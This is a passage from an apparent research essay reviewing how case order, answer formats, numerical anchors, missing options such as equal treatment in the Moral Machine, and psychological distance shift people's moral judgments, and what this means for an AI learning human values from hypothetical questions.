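The 2015 study did find that philosophers' answers about another principle depended on which cases they had seen. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% said it was morally better to harm one person face to face than in a less personal way, if doing so helps several others, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push, in which the agent uses bare hands. This was one of several such tests, so the result deserves some caution.

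### Learning from the first case

An order effect is not always a mistake. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, in a critique that Schwitzgebel discusses, point out that most experiments record an answer after each case. If people learn something relevant to Switch from answering Push, such as how uncomfortable they are with sacrificing someone, they would be reasonable to judge Switch differently afterwards. Horne and Livengood add that perception also has order effects, and people don't take these as a reason to stop trusting their eyes.

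Schwitzgebel replies that professional ethicists are unlikely to learn much about trolley cases from a short questionnaire. That seems right, but the reply is weaker for ordinary respondents, and weaker still for Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals, where the issue may be new to the person. In those cases, it is hard to tell whether an earlier question distorted the answer to a later one or improved it.

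Another critic, the philosopher Regina Rini, finds it odd that experts show order effects at all. If someone asked Peter Singer whether we should help distant strangers, he wouldn't need to work out an answer, because he has been giving the same one for over forty years. A person who is remembering an answer should give the same one whichever case comes first. Rini suspects that the philosophers who shifted either had never formed a settled view about trolleys or knew that their view varied. The 2015 study tried to check this by asking philosophers how stable their opinions were, and those who claimed stable opinions were no steadier than the others. Rini replies that few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable, so the question may not have identified those with settled views.

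If Rini is right, order mainly affects people who are forming an answer and would not affect a settled preference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect that order would not sway a philosopher such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on these cases, but they haven't found a level of expertise at which the effect goes away.

It is also unclear how much order matters outside experiments. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's 2012 post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka suggests that order may have influenced philosophy. Most moral philosophers accept diverting the trolley in a variant where the side track loops back towards the five and the one person's body stops the trolley. They first met this case in Thomson's work, alongside Switch. When Otsuka showed undergraduates a case like Push and then a looping case of his own, most of those who voted rejected the diversion. Schwitzgebel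 and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers and saw no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions.

### Why Push changes Switch

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which make different predictions.

Perhaps the simplest explanation is that people want to be consistent. The two cases look alike, with one death and five survivors, so someone who has just condemned the shove may feel awkward about approving of the diversion. This predicts that the second answer will move towards the first, whichever case comes first. But answers to Push barely change with the order, so this explanation requires an extra assumption, for example that most people are too sure that pushing is wrong to change their answer.

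Another explanation is that emotion carries over. Joshua Greene, a psychologist, has argued that Push provokes an automatic aversion, while Switch leaves room for weighing harms and benefits. If the aversion lingers, it will make Switch seem worse, but calm deliberation about Switch can't prevent the aversion to Push. This explains the asymmetry, but it also predicts that other upsetting material will affect Switch and that the effect will disappear when neither case is upsetting.

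Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, propose that people transfer part of a causal model, their picture of what leads to what. In Push, a single chain runs from the shove to the victim's death to the rescue. In Switch, diverting the trolley leads separately to the rescue and to the death. People who see Switch alone tend to focus on the path to the rescue. After Push, they have been thinking about a path from an action to a death, and they can find the same path in Switch, so they pay more attention to it. In the reverse order, they look for a path from the action to the rescue that avoids the death, and Push doesn't have one.

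In 2013, Horne, Derek Powell and Joseph Spino offered a different account based on changes in belief. In their experiments, considering Push weakened people's belief in the importance of saving lives, while considering Switch had little effect on it. This difference predicts the usual asymmetry and makes the order effect look more like the learning that Horne and Livengood describe.

Wiegmann and Okan tested the emotional explanation by having some participants read an upsetting story before Switch, either about incest or about a couple who let their baby starve while they played an online game. Neither story changed the ratings of Switch. Reading Push first lowered the average rating from 4.02 to 3.28 on a six-point scale, so a bad mood alone evidently doesn't explain the effect.

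In another of their experiments, the person on the bridge died without anyone being saved. Reading this case first had no significant effect on ratings of Switch, which averaged 4.26 afterwards and 4.4 on its own. This is another problem for the emotional explanation, but it fits the belief account well, because people can reject a killing that saves nobody however important they think saving lives is. The result is slightly awkward for the causal model, since the shove still leads to the death. Wiegmann and Waldmann could reply that, without a rescue, the two cases share too little structure for people to map one onto the other.

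Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory does better with a case in which the agent saves five people by pushing them off the track, and the train goes on to kill someone further along. The agent still pushes people, but the push leads directly to the rescue. The theory predicts no order effect between this case and Push because neither has an ambiguous structure, and none appeared.

### Sacrificing teacups

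In *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023) tried to separate the explanations by removing the emotion. They first repeated the standard experiment with 162 people. Participants rated Switch as less acceptable when it came after Push (d = 0.60), but order did not affect ratings of Push. A later experiment in the paper gave d = 0.69 for Switch. These figures are close to the 0.62 from 2015 and to the d of about 0.57 implied by Wiegmann and Okan's averages. Few effects in this field are so consistent across experiments, although Wiegmann took part in three of the four. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later studies have also confirmed that order affects professional philosophers.

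Mihailov and colleagues next replaced Push with a remotely operated trapdoor. The gap between responses to the two cases again depended on the order, but the order did not significantly change responses to either case alone. They take this as evidence against the emotional explanation, because the trapdoor involves no physical force. But dropping someone to their death is still fairly upsetting, and an interaction without a clear change in either case is weak evidence. The 2015 results for Drop are stronger evidence that the order effect does not require hands-on violence.

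The more informative experiments used teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will break only one. In the other, the only way to protect the cups is to throw one of them at a toy truck. These cases have the same causal structures as Switch and Push, but nobody gets hurt, so the causal model predicts the usual asymmetric effect and the emotional explanation predicts none.

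When 333 people judged whether the action broke a household rule against breaking teacups, order made no difference. But when 311 others judged whether the person *should* do it, they found diverting the train less acceptable after considering the throw (d = 0.45), and the throw more acceptable after considering the diversion (d = 0.27).

Neither theory predicts this pattern. Mihailov and colleagues still think their results favour the causal model overall, and suggest that causal paths matter less when the objects at stake have no moral status. They may be right, but they added this condition after seeing the data. A wish to be consistent explains the second teacup result more simply. Few people have firm views about teacups, so their answer to either case can change to match the other, whereas most people object to pushing someone off a bridge, so their answer to Push stays the same. Mihailov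 and colleagues call the two-way effect a puzzle and want to see it replicated.

### Legal cases

Experiments with legal cases are also hard to reconcile with the consistency explanation. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all without legal training. The first three tested whether an earlier case changes a later verdict. Order matters more in law than in most areas because courts follow earlier decisions, so the chance timing of a case could affect rulings for years.

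In the first study, 199 people imagined being a judge. A hospital patient wanted to end his life there so that his organs could save two other people, and the court had to decide whether this was lawful. In one case the patient had multiple sclerosis, and in the other he had long-term depression. Participants granted the multiple sclerosis application 62% of the time when it came first but 39% when it followed the depression case. The depression case was already unpopular, and its acceptability rating did not change significantly with order. This pattern of order effects closely resembles the one for Switch and Push.

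The second study took its cases from *R v Dudley and Stephens*, an 1884 English trial of shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. In the "apprentice" version, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill the youngest of the three survivors. In the "captain" version, all three draw lots and the captain loses. Participants acted as jurors and decided whether the killers were guilty of murder or had a defence of duress.

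Here the second answer moved away from the first. Jurors rated the apprentice's killers at 51.5 out of 100 for reasonableness when that case came first, but at 36.2 after the more acceptable captain case (d = 0.51). The third study found the same effect in verdicts, with 71% of those who saw only the apprentice case voting to convict, compared with 92% of those who had just judged the captain case. Because the verdicts changed as well as the ratings, the participants were not simply using the rating scale differently.

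Someone who wanted to be consistent would have been more lenient towards the apprentice's killers after excusing the captain's killers. Lingering emotion does not fit the results well either. Both stories are gruesome, so either could make jurors harsher towards the next defendant, but the apprentice case, which is more disturbing, had the smaller effect on the case that followed.

The remaining experiments make it less likely that the captain case has its effect by making people notice that the sailors could have drawn lots. In the third study, some jurors instead heard a prosecutor point out that drawing lots would have been fairer, and 75% of them convicted, not significantly more than the 71% of those who heard nothing. In the fourth, students who discussed the apprentice case in groups before giving their own verdicts convicted at the same rate as students who worked alone (72%). In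 the fifth, the prosecutor told the story of the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving crew had drawn lots. Afterwards, 37% of these jurors mentioned a fairer way of choosing the victim, compared with 9% of a control group, but they were not significantly more likely to convict.

People may have to judge the fairer case themselves before it affects their view of the other one. They might also be comparing the two sets of defendants rather than learning a new fact. None of the experiments tests these possibilities. No theory yet reliably predicts whether answering an earlier case will make the next answer more similar to the first, less similar or no different.

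This makes order effects hard to correct. Researchers usually give half the participants each sequence and average the results, but asymmetric effects don't cancel out. In the 2015 study, the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first, 4.2 when it came second, and 3.7 across both orders. An AI that learned from the combined average would learn a mixture of the two responses. It would use 3.2 under Armstrong's rule of counting only first reactions, although 4.2 might be the better-informed answer if the earlier case taught people something about Switch.

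## Answer formats, side-by-side comparison and numerical anchors

An AI that asks a person only one question, in fixed wording, still has to choose an answer format. It could ask which of two acts is worse, how the person would score each act, or how many lives one would have to save to be as good as the other. Under procedure invariance, these methods should all give the same ranking, but they often don't.

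### Choosing and pricing gambles

The classic demonstration comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They designed pairs of bets with almost the same expected value, which is the average result of playing a bet many times. One pair was:

- The P bet (for probability): a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its expected value is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95.
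- The $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Its expected value is 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in 12 such pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the six pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in detail, the students chose the P bet about half the time, but after 83% of those choices they put a higher price on the $ bet. When they chose the $ bet, they put a higher price on the P bet only 6% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random errors alone could not produce this imbalance. Indifference doesn't explain it either, because the students said their preferences were just as strong in the pairs they later reversed as in the others.

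Another 14 students played the bets for money on a roulette wheel, after careful instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven of them still reversed at least once.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from its prize and adjusting downwards for its other features. The $ bet's $16 prize needs a large adjustment and the P bet's $4 prize needs hardly any, so people who adjust too little will overprice the $ bet. When people choose between the two bets, they have no such starting point, and the P bet's better odds can count for more.

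The inconsistency could cost someone money. In a transcript Lichtenstein and Slovic released, a student had repeatedly chosen a P bet over a $ bet, but his final prices were 400 points for the P bet and 550 for the $ bet. An experimenter could sell him the $ bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the P bet he preferred, and buy the P bet back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet. Of the 11 students interviewed after the roulette experiment, six changed their answers after a little persuasion and three more did so after hearing about a trick like this one. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings.

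The usual explanation for such reversals is that people construct their preferences when asked, but *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) notes that some researchers instead think choices, prices or both measure preferences badly. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) offers some support for this second view. Its experiments reproduced the usual reversals, then eliminated them by making the bets easier to compare with prices. If that result is general, part of the problem is that bets are hard to translate into dollars, and a better-designed question could help. Moral questions may be harder to fix this way, since most people have no practice at translating an act of violence into a number of lives.

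### Choosing, rating and matching in moral dilemmas

In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 participants to look for the same kind of inconsistency in moral judgment. They used pairs of sacrificial dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone kills a person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, and saves 5 others. In the other, someone kills a person directly and with horrifying violence, but saves 100. Participants therefore have to weigh how gruesome the killing is against how many people it saves.

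Three tasks can reveal how a participant makes this trade:

- **Choice:** the participant says which of the two acts is more morally right.
- **Rating:** the participant scores each act for moral rightness, and the act with the higher score counts as preferred.
- **Matching:** the experimenter leaves out one of the numbers of lives saved, and the participant fills in the number that would make the acts equally right.

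Matching reveals a preference indirectly. Suppose the missing number is the 100 people saved by the direct killing. A participant writes 40, meaning that the direct killing would have to save 40 people to be as right as the indirect killing that saves 5. The direct killing saves 100, more than the 40 required, so the participant implicitly prefers it. An answer of 300 would imply a preference for the indirect killing.

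Participants favoured the direct killing much more often when matching than when choosing or rating. On average, they favoured it in 60% of pairs when choosing and 92% when matching. In a separate experiment, the figures were 53% for rating and 93% for matching. These figures come from a 2023 poster, Landy, Lemli and colleagues' *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, whose set of studies differs slightly from the published one.

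Similar gaps appear in medical ethics. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked which of two programs for treating an invented cancer would be more ethical to fund. One program saved a larger percentage of patients, and the other relieved an unpleasant symptom such as chest pain or migraine. Again, matching favoured the program that saved more lives.

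| Study | Favoured saving more lives, choice or rating | Favoured saving more lives, matching | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landy and colleagues: choice against matching | 60% | 92% | 1.26 |
| Landy and colleagues: rating against matching | 53% | 93% | 1.45 |
| Landy and colleagues: same people, about two weeks apart | 53% | 86% | 0.81 |
| Lemli and Landy: different people | 60% | 85% | 0.75 |
| Lemli and Landy: same people, about two weeks apart | 44% | 59% | 0.31 |

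Most of these effects are large by the standards of this field, but the average crosses 50% only in the last row, which has the smallest effect. In the sacrificial dilemmas, participants favoured the direct killing slightly more often than not, even when choosing or rating. Some people's answers reversed between formats, but a majority vote would have had the same winner under every format.

The last row also helps to separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. For a typical pair of programs, about 29% of the students who expressed a preference both times switched in the predicted direction, and about 17% switched in the opposite direction. Nearly half changed their answer, but much of that change was unrelated to the usual effect of matching. Students who did better on a test of analytic thinking showed fewer predicted reversals relative to opposite ones, though the correlation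 was modest (r = −0.25). The researchers asked these questions in the same sessions as those for Landy and colleagues' two-week study, so most of the students probably took part in both, and the two results are not independent.

The usual explanation for the difference between matching and choosing is the prominence hypothesis, which Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic proposed in 1988. It holds that the more important feature of an option influences choosing more than it influences matching. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which 48% of people selected an option when choosing, but only 12% did so implicitly when matching. The hypothesis is hard to apply to moral dilemmas because it is difficult to decide in advance which feature is more important. Lemli and Landy note that people could reasonably regard either survival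 or suffering as more important.

Another possibility is that matching gives extra weight to whatever the question expresses as a number. Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?* by asking how much punishment negligent people deserved and varying whether the negligence or the outcome was given as a number. Their 2024 poster on the same project, *Noticing Numbers or Noticing Negligence?*, describes some of the cases. In one study, drivers had drunk different numbers of beers and hit either a pedestrian or a parked car. In another, they were "a little buzzed" or "extremely drunk" and killed either two people or eight. Answers in the matching task followed whichever feature was numerical. Choices mostly followed the outcome, while ratings depended more on the degree of negligence. Choices and ratings had agreed closely in the earlier experiments,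 but because they differed here, an AI can't safely treat them as interchangeable.

Numbers may have so much influence in matching because of anchoring, in which a number pulls a later judgment towards it. The participant always sees one number while filling in the other. If the visible number is 5, it may pull the answer down to 20 or 30, well below 100. If it is 100, it may pull the answer up well above 5. In both cases the experimenter will conclude that the participant prefers to save the 100. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, the matching results partly reflect the numbers on the page and exaggerate how much people care about saving more lives.

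Landy and colleagues' poster also describes a task with no comparison act. Participants who answered yes or no approved of directly killing one person to save 50 in an average of 4.0 of six scenarios. Others stated the minimum number of lives that would justify the killing, and their answers implied approval in an average of 5.6 of the six (d = 0.96). Asking for a minimum may have suggested that some number must be enough. Someone who thinks the killing is always wrong can easily answer no to a yes-or-no question, but has no obvious number to give when asked for a minimum.

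### Judging cases together or apart

The remaining reversal in Landy and colleagues' research depends on whether people see a direct and an indirect killing together. In separate evaluation, one group rates only the direct killings and another only the indirect ones. In joint evaluation, participants see both acts on the same page and rate each.

According to the poster, the indirect killing received an average rating of 1.32 in separate evaluation, compared with 0.13 for the direct killing, where higher numbers mean more right. In joint evaluation the averages were 0.50 and 0.59. The order changed, but a difference of 0.09 is tiny next to a standard deviation of nearly 3. The significance test (p = 0.01) showed that the gap between the two acts changed, not that people who saw both acts preferred the direct killing. A cautious reading is that joint evaluation turned a clear preference into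 a tie. The published article reports the same switch in three studies, including one in which the same people rated the acts both separately and jointly, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee explains such reversals by how easy each feature is to evaluate alone. Almost anyone can see that a brutal killing is terrible without comparing it to anything. It is harder to say how much credit an act deserves for saving 100 people without comparing it to one that saves only 5. Lemli and Landy's third study fits this account. People who saw one medical program at a time gave the two kinds similar average ratings, while people who saw them in pairs preferred the one that saved more patients (d = 0.49). But about half of the participants failed a comprehension check and were left out of the analysis.

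As with the order effects, seeing Switch and Push side by side tends to make people judge them alike. Barak Corren and colleagues (2016) found that people who considered the cases together tended to reject the distinction between intended deaths and side effects. They either approved of both actions because each saves more lives, or rejected both because each requires someone to act. When participants had to choose between two harmful actions, they preferred the one that saved more lives, even though they found it more aversive.

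It is debatable whether these changes violate procedure invariance. Someone who sees a second act learns what else could happen, and may understand the first act better. But the comparison could also draw attention to a difference, such as the number of lives, that the person would otherwise have considered less important. Armstrong's function J takes two sets of states, so an AI that followed the proposal literally would use joint evaluation. It would learn how people compare acts presented side by side, which may not match how they react to a single act in ordinary life.

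### The missing option in the Moral Machine

Lemli and Landy left out answers that treated two programs as equal. Such answers were common in the rating task and impossible in the choice task. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of how preferences change, but teaching values to an AI requires data on when people have no preference or object to having one.

This problem led to a public dispute over the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about driverless cars from 2.3 million people. Visitors saw a car that could not stop in time and chose which of two groups it should kill. Their choices showed strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, and weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high social status. Visitors could not say that a car should ignore such differences.

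In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave about half of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain a simplified version of this choice. The others had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to seven of the eight questions, the exception being whether to save more people or fewer.

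These answers are consistent. A person might prefer equal treatment to saving women, and saving women to saving men. The two-option question records the second preference but misses the first, which matters more. An AI that learned only from the two-option version might program a car to kill men rather than women, a policy almost everyone would reject if equal treatment were an option.

In a published reply, Edmond Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, pointed out that Bigman and Gray's first two options mentioned killing, while the third only mentioned treating lives equally. An equally accurate third option would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study of 843 people, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom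 to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment remained high for gender (92.6%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to save law-abiding people over lawbreakers. Awad and colleagues note that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The framing effect is therefore substantial, but too small to explain most of the support for equality.

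Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had finished their decisions and then adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common answer was the midpoint, which meant equal treatment, but users still clearly preferred to save the young and the law-abiding. The slider answers clearly differed from the earlier choices only for social status. This is strong evidence that the forced choices were not all misleading. But each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier decisions, which could have acted as an anchor. Awad and colleagues partly addressed this by analysing only the sliders that users had moved, and found the same pattern, though someone who moves a slider may still leave it too close to where it started.

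"Equal treatment" combines several possible answers. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a car heading towards a woman that could swerve and kill a man instead. A car that ignores gender might choose at random, alternate from one accident to the next, or always stay on course. Choosing at random gives both people the same chance of survival, while staying on course kills the woman. Participants mainly wanted the car to ignore personal characteristics, and the most popular way to do this was to stay on course. Bigman and Gray's third option did not distinguish between these policies, so adding a missing option can reveal that others are missing too.

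### Numerical anchors and orderly answers

Questions that ask for a number pose a further difficulty, because people can agree about how bad something is without knowing what number to give it. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, asked people eligible for jury service about personal injury cases. They largely agreed on how outrageous the defendants' behaviour was and how severe the punishment should be, but their dollar awards were erratic. The choice of unit matters too. Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022), in *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, found that people who want rewards or punishments to be equal generally don't consider that they could make them equal in a different unit. For example, giving two employees the same number of extra days off is equal in days but unequal in money if one earns more per day.

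When people are unsure of a quantity, even an irrelevant number can influence their estimate. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65, and people then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. The effect has replicated well, and *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) notes that the Many Labs project found anchoring effects two to three times as large as the original ones.

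Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked in 2003 whether anchors affect what people want, as well as how they answer factual questions. They had business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers, say whether they would pay that many dollars for various products, and then state the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for those in the bottom fifth. But nearly everyone offered more for a rare wine than for an average one, for instance. Ariely and colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness", because the overall level of the prices was arbitrary but the prices were sensible relative to each other.

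Later research suggests the original effect was unusually large. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak anchoring in prices for ordinary goods and lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of Ariely and colleagues' experiments, in which people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. The effect was much smaller than the original and not statistically significant. A 2021 meta-analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides found a moderate average effect of anchors on prices. An obviously random number may have little or no effect on what people will pay, at least for familiar products.

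Even a weaker form of coherent arbitrariness would be a problem for Armstrong's proposal. The size of J represents how strongly someone prefers one situation to another, and an AI needs it to weigh that preference against others. If an early number raised all of a person's later answers by the same proportion, the AI would still get the ranking right but would misjudge the strengths. Checking the answers for consistency would not reveal the error.

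### Why anchors work

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting at the prize and adjusting too little. Insufficient adjustment is also one of the main explanations of anchoring in general. It fits cases where people have a reason to start from the anchor, but it is less clear why anyone would start from a number on a wheel.

A second explanation, selective accessibility, is that the question usually asked with an anchor brings to mind reasons for an answer near it. A judge who considers whether a sentence should be longer or shorter than 10 years may think of reasons for a sentence of about 10 years, and these may influence the final decision. Under a third explanation, scale distortion, the anchor changes what other numbers seem to mean. After thinking about 30 years in prison, a judge may feel that 10 years is a short sentence. People may also take an anchor as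 advice when it comes from someone who might know something.

In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) compared some of these theories using 29 studies with 8,549 participants, who made numerical decisions such as damages awards or prison terms. Selective accessibility predicts a stronger effect when participants first compare their answer with the anchor, and scale distortion predicts a weaker one when the response scale has fixed limits. Neither pattern appeared, although Imhoff and Nickolaus mention an earlier experiment in which the anchoring effect disappeared when participants did not have to evaluate the anchor.

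### Anchors in legal and moral judgment

The largest body of evidence on anchors in questions with a moral side comes from legal decisions. Bystranowski and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.58 in studies with a control group that saw no anchor (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.73), and d = 0.91 in studies without one (0.69 to 1.12). The second figure is probably larger because those studies compare a high anchor with a low one, which pull answers in opposite directions. If answers follow a bell curve, d = 0.58 means that about 72% of people who saw a high anchor would give a higher number than the control group's average.

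Bystranowski and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller. A lawyer's demand is less arbitrary than a number from a wheel of fortune, because a judge could reasonably assume that a high demand reflects a serious case. So some of the measured effect may come from people using relevant information.

Courts hear from both sides, so a sentencing case can test what happens when anchors conflict. Imhoff and Nickolaus gave 475 German law students the file of a man who had killed another with a bottle in a bar. The prosecution asked for either 105 or 153 months in prison, and the defence suggested either 27 or 75. Both demands affected the students' sentences, whichever came first. The spread of the sentences suggested that some students had followed the prosecution and others the defence. An AI that took the average sentence as the group's view might therefore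 choose a number that few of the students would support.

There is much less direct evidence about anchors in moral dilemmas. *The effect of probability anchors in moral decision making* (Brand and Oaksford, 2015) reports two experiments that added information to dilemmas meant to anchor participants' beliefs about how likely the outcomes were. Both explicit and implied anchors changed how permissible participants found the actions, even in dilemmas where people usually seem to follow moral rules rather than weigh consequences.

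The result shows that moral judgments respond to suggested probabilities, but this is reasonable if participants took the numbers as facts about the case. Pushing someone off a bridge is harder to defend when it will probably fail to stop the trolley. A clearer test would use numbers that participants knew to be random, such as digits from their own phone numbers, and check whether these changed how many lives they thought would justify a killing. Until large experiments of that kind exist, it would be unwise to apply the legal figures to moral hypotheticals in general, especially yes-or-no ones.

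## Abstract wording, concrete wording and psychological distance

A question-writer also decides how specific a hypothetical is, and when and where to set it. In the question about the Neanderthals, Armstrong could ask whether the tribe should have human rights, or whether a hospital may turn away an injured Neanderthal child. The tribe could appear in the next town tomorrow, or on another continent next year.

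Psychologists have claimed that distance in time, space or likelihood makes people think more abstractly, and so changes their judgments. They have also claimed, with much better evidence, that people answer an abstract question differently from a question about a concrete case. These claims are separate, since a question about next year can still be concrete.

### Construal-level theory

Psychologists use the word "construal" for how abstractly or concretely a person pictures something. According to construal-level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began developing in the 1990s, people picture distant things by their essential features and near things in detail. Someone moving house might think about a fresh start a year before the move and about packing boxes the day before. The theory covers distance in time and space, social distance (how different another person is from oneself)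 and how unlikely something is.

If people think more abstractly about unlikely events, this affects moral hypotheticals in general. For example, the discovery of a surviving tribe of Neanderthals is very unlikely, so people would think about it more abstractly than if it really happened, and their answers might not match their real reactions.

The theory also seems to predict that people will judge distant acts more strictly by principle, because moral principles are general, while excuses and extenuating circumstances are details. Tal Eyal, Liberman and Trope tested this in Israel in 2008. In one of their cases, a brother and sister have sex once, using two forms of contraception, and keep it secret. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In a third, a woman cuts up an old flag for cleaning rags.

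Participants who imagined these acts happening next year judged them more harshly than those who imagined them happening tomorrow. The two groups also seemed to picture the acts differently. *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences* reports that people tended to describe the distant version of the flag case as desecrating a national symbol rather than as cutting up a flag. Participants gave more credit to good deeds with a mixed motive, such as a donation that raises a company's sales, when the deeds were further in the future.

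### Conflicting results on moral judgment

Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, tried to change how abstractly people thought directly, rather than by changing the distance. They asked 34 American students about improving their health. Half wrote why they would do it, then why that reason mattered, and so on, with each answer more abstract than the last. The other half wrote how they would do it, in increasingly concrete steps. Both groups then judged Eyal's cases and one about cheating in an exam, believing that these judgments were for another study.

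The "why" group judged more leniently than the "how" group, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Its average rating was 2.5, compared with 3.7 for the "how" group, on a scale where 5 was the harshest. Three more small experiments had similar results, including one in which concrete thinking made people rate good deeds as more moral. Gong and Medin then repeated Eyal's comparison of tomorrow and next year with 36 students and also found the opposite of the original result.

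They suggest that concrete thinking may make an act more vivid and so provoke a stronger reaction, or that details meant to excuse the act may seem like poor excuses. Both explanations are plausible, but if details can make a judgment either harsher or milder, construal-level theory doesn't firmly predict either result.

Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to settle the matter in Belgrade, using materials from both teams and mostly larger samples. They got three different answers:

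- **Time:** imagining an act next year rather than tomorrow made no significant difference, either for 116 students judging bad acts or for 84 judging good ones. When Žeželj and Jokić pooled the data on bad acts from Israel, the United States and Serbia (210 people), the groups differed by 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.19.
- **Social distance:** 105 students judged acts more harshly from another person's viewpoint than from their own, by about 0.6 standard deviations. This agrees with Eyal and colleagues.
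- **How and why:** 48 students were harsher after thinking about "how", as Gong and Medin had found. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations in Serbia and 0.3 in the pooled data from three countries (163 people).

Gong and Medin suggested that Israelis and Americans might differ in how they treat excuses or emotions. But students at one Serbian university judged more harshly with greater social distance and more leniently when thinking abstractly. The theory treats social distance and abstract thinking as closely linked, and culture can't easily explain why they had opposite effects.

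The result for social distance may also have a simpler explanation. Students in the "distant" group thought of a particular person they knew and judged the acts from a third-person viewpoint. Some may have been guessing what that person would say, and they could reasonably assume that other people are stricter than they are. An AI meant to learn someone's own values should not ask the question this way.

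Distance may change which facts people consider important without changing how harshly they judge on average. *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions* reports an experiment with roughly 150 people in which distance had no significant effect on average harshness. But whether the actor had intended the broader outcome affected ratings about twice as much among people far from the actor as among people near the actor. This is only one small study, and small studies of this theory have a poor record.

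### Large replications

The theory's more basic claim, that distance makes people think abstractly, once seemed well supported. A 2015 meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments found a medium-sized effect. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. Seventy-eight labs in 27 countries and regions randomly assigned 11,775 people to one of four experiments, each with a near and a distant version.

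Participants chose between two descriptions of each everyday action. For locking a door, the concrete option was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". People who chose the abstract option more often were presumably thinking more abstractly. A positive d in the table means that distance led people to choose the abstract option more often, as the theory predicts.

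| Type of distance | Distant version, compared with near version | Original d | New d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting next year, not tomorrow | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new apartment in a distant city, not nearby | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | Actions of a dissimilar person, not a similar one | No original study | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A friend has a 5% chance of moving, not 95% | No original study | 0.03 |

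The effect of time was less than a tenth of the effect in the original study, which had only 32 participants. Participants chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19 when they imagined acting next year and 9.1 when they imagined acting tomorrow. The effects of space and likelihood were not distinguishable from zero. The negative result for social distance seems to come from the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tend to be more flattering, and people chose flattering descriptions for those who resembled them. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect was 0.006.

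*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at the 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), repeated 20 randomly selected published studies of the theory with two and a half times as many participants, 6,513 in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, equivalent to a d below about 0.2. In a 2022 Replication Index blog post, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, a critic had similarly predicted that the multilab project would find a true effect below d = 0.2.

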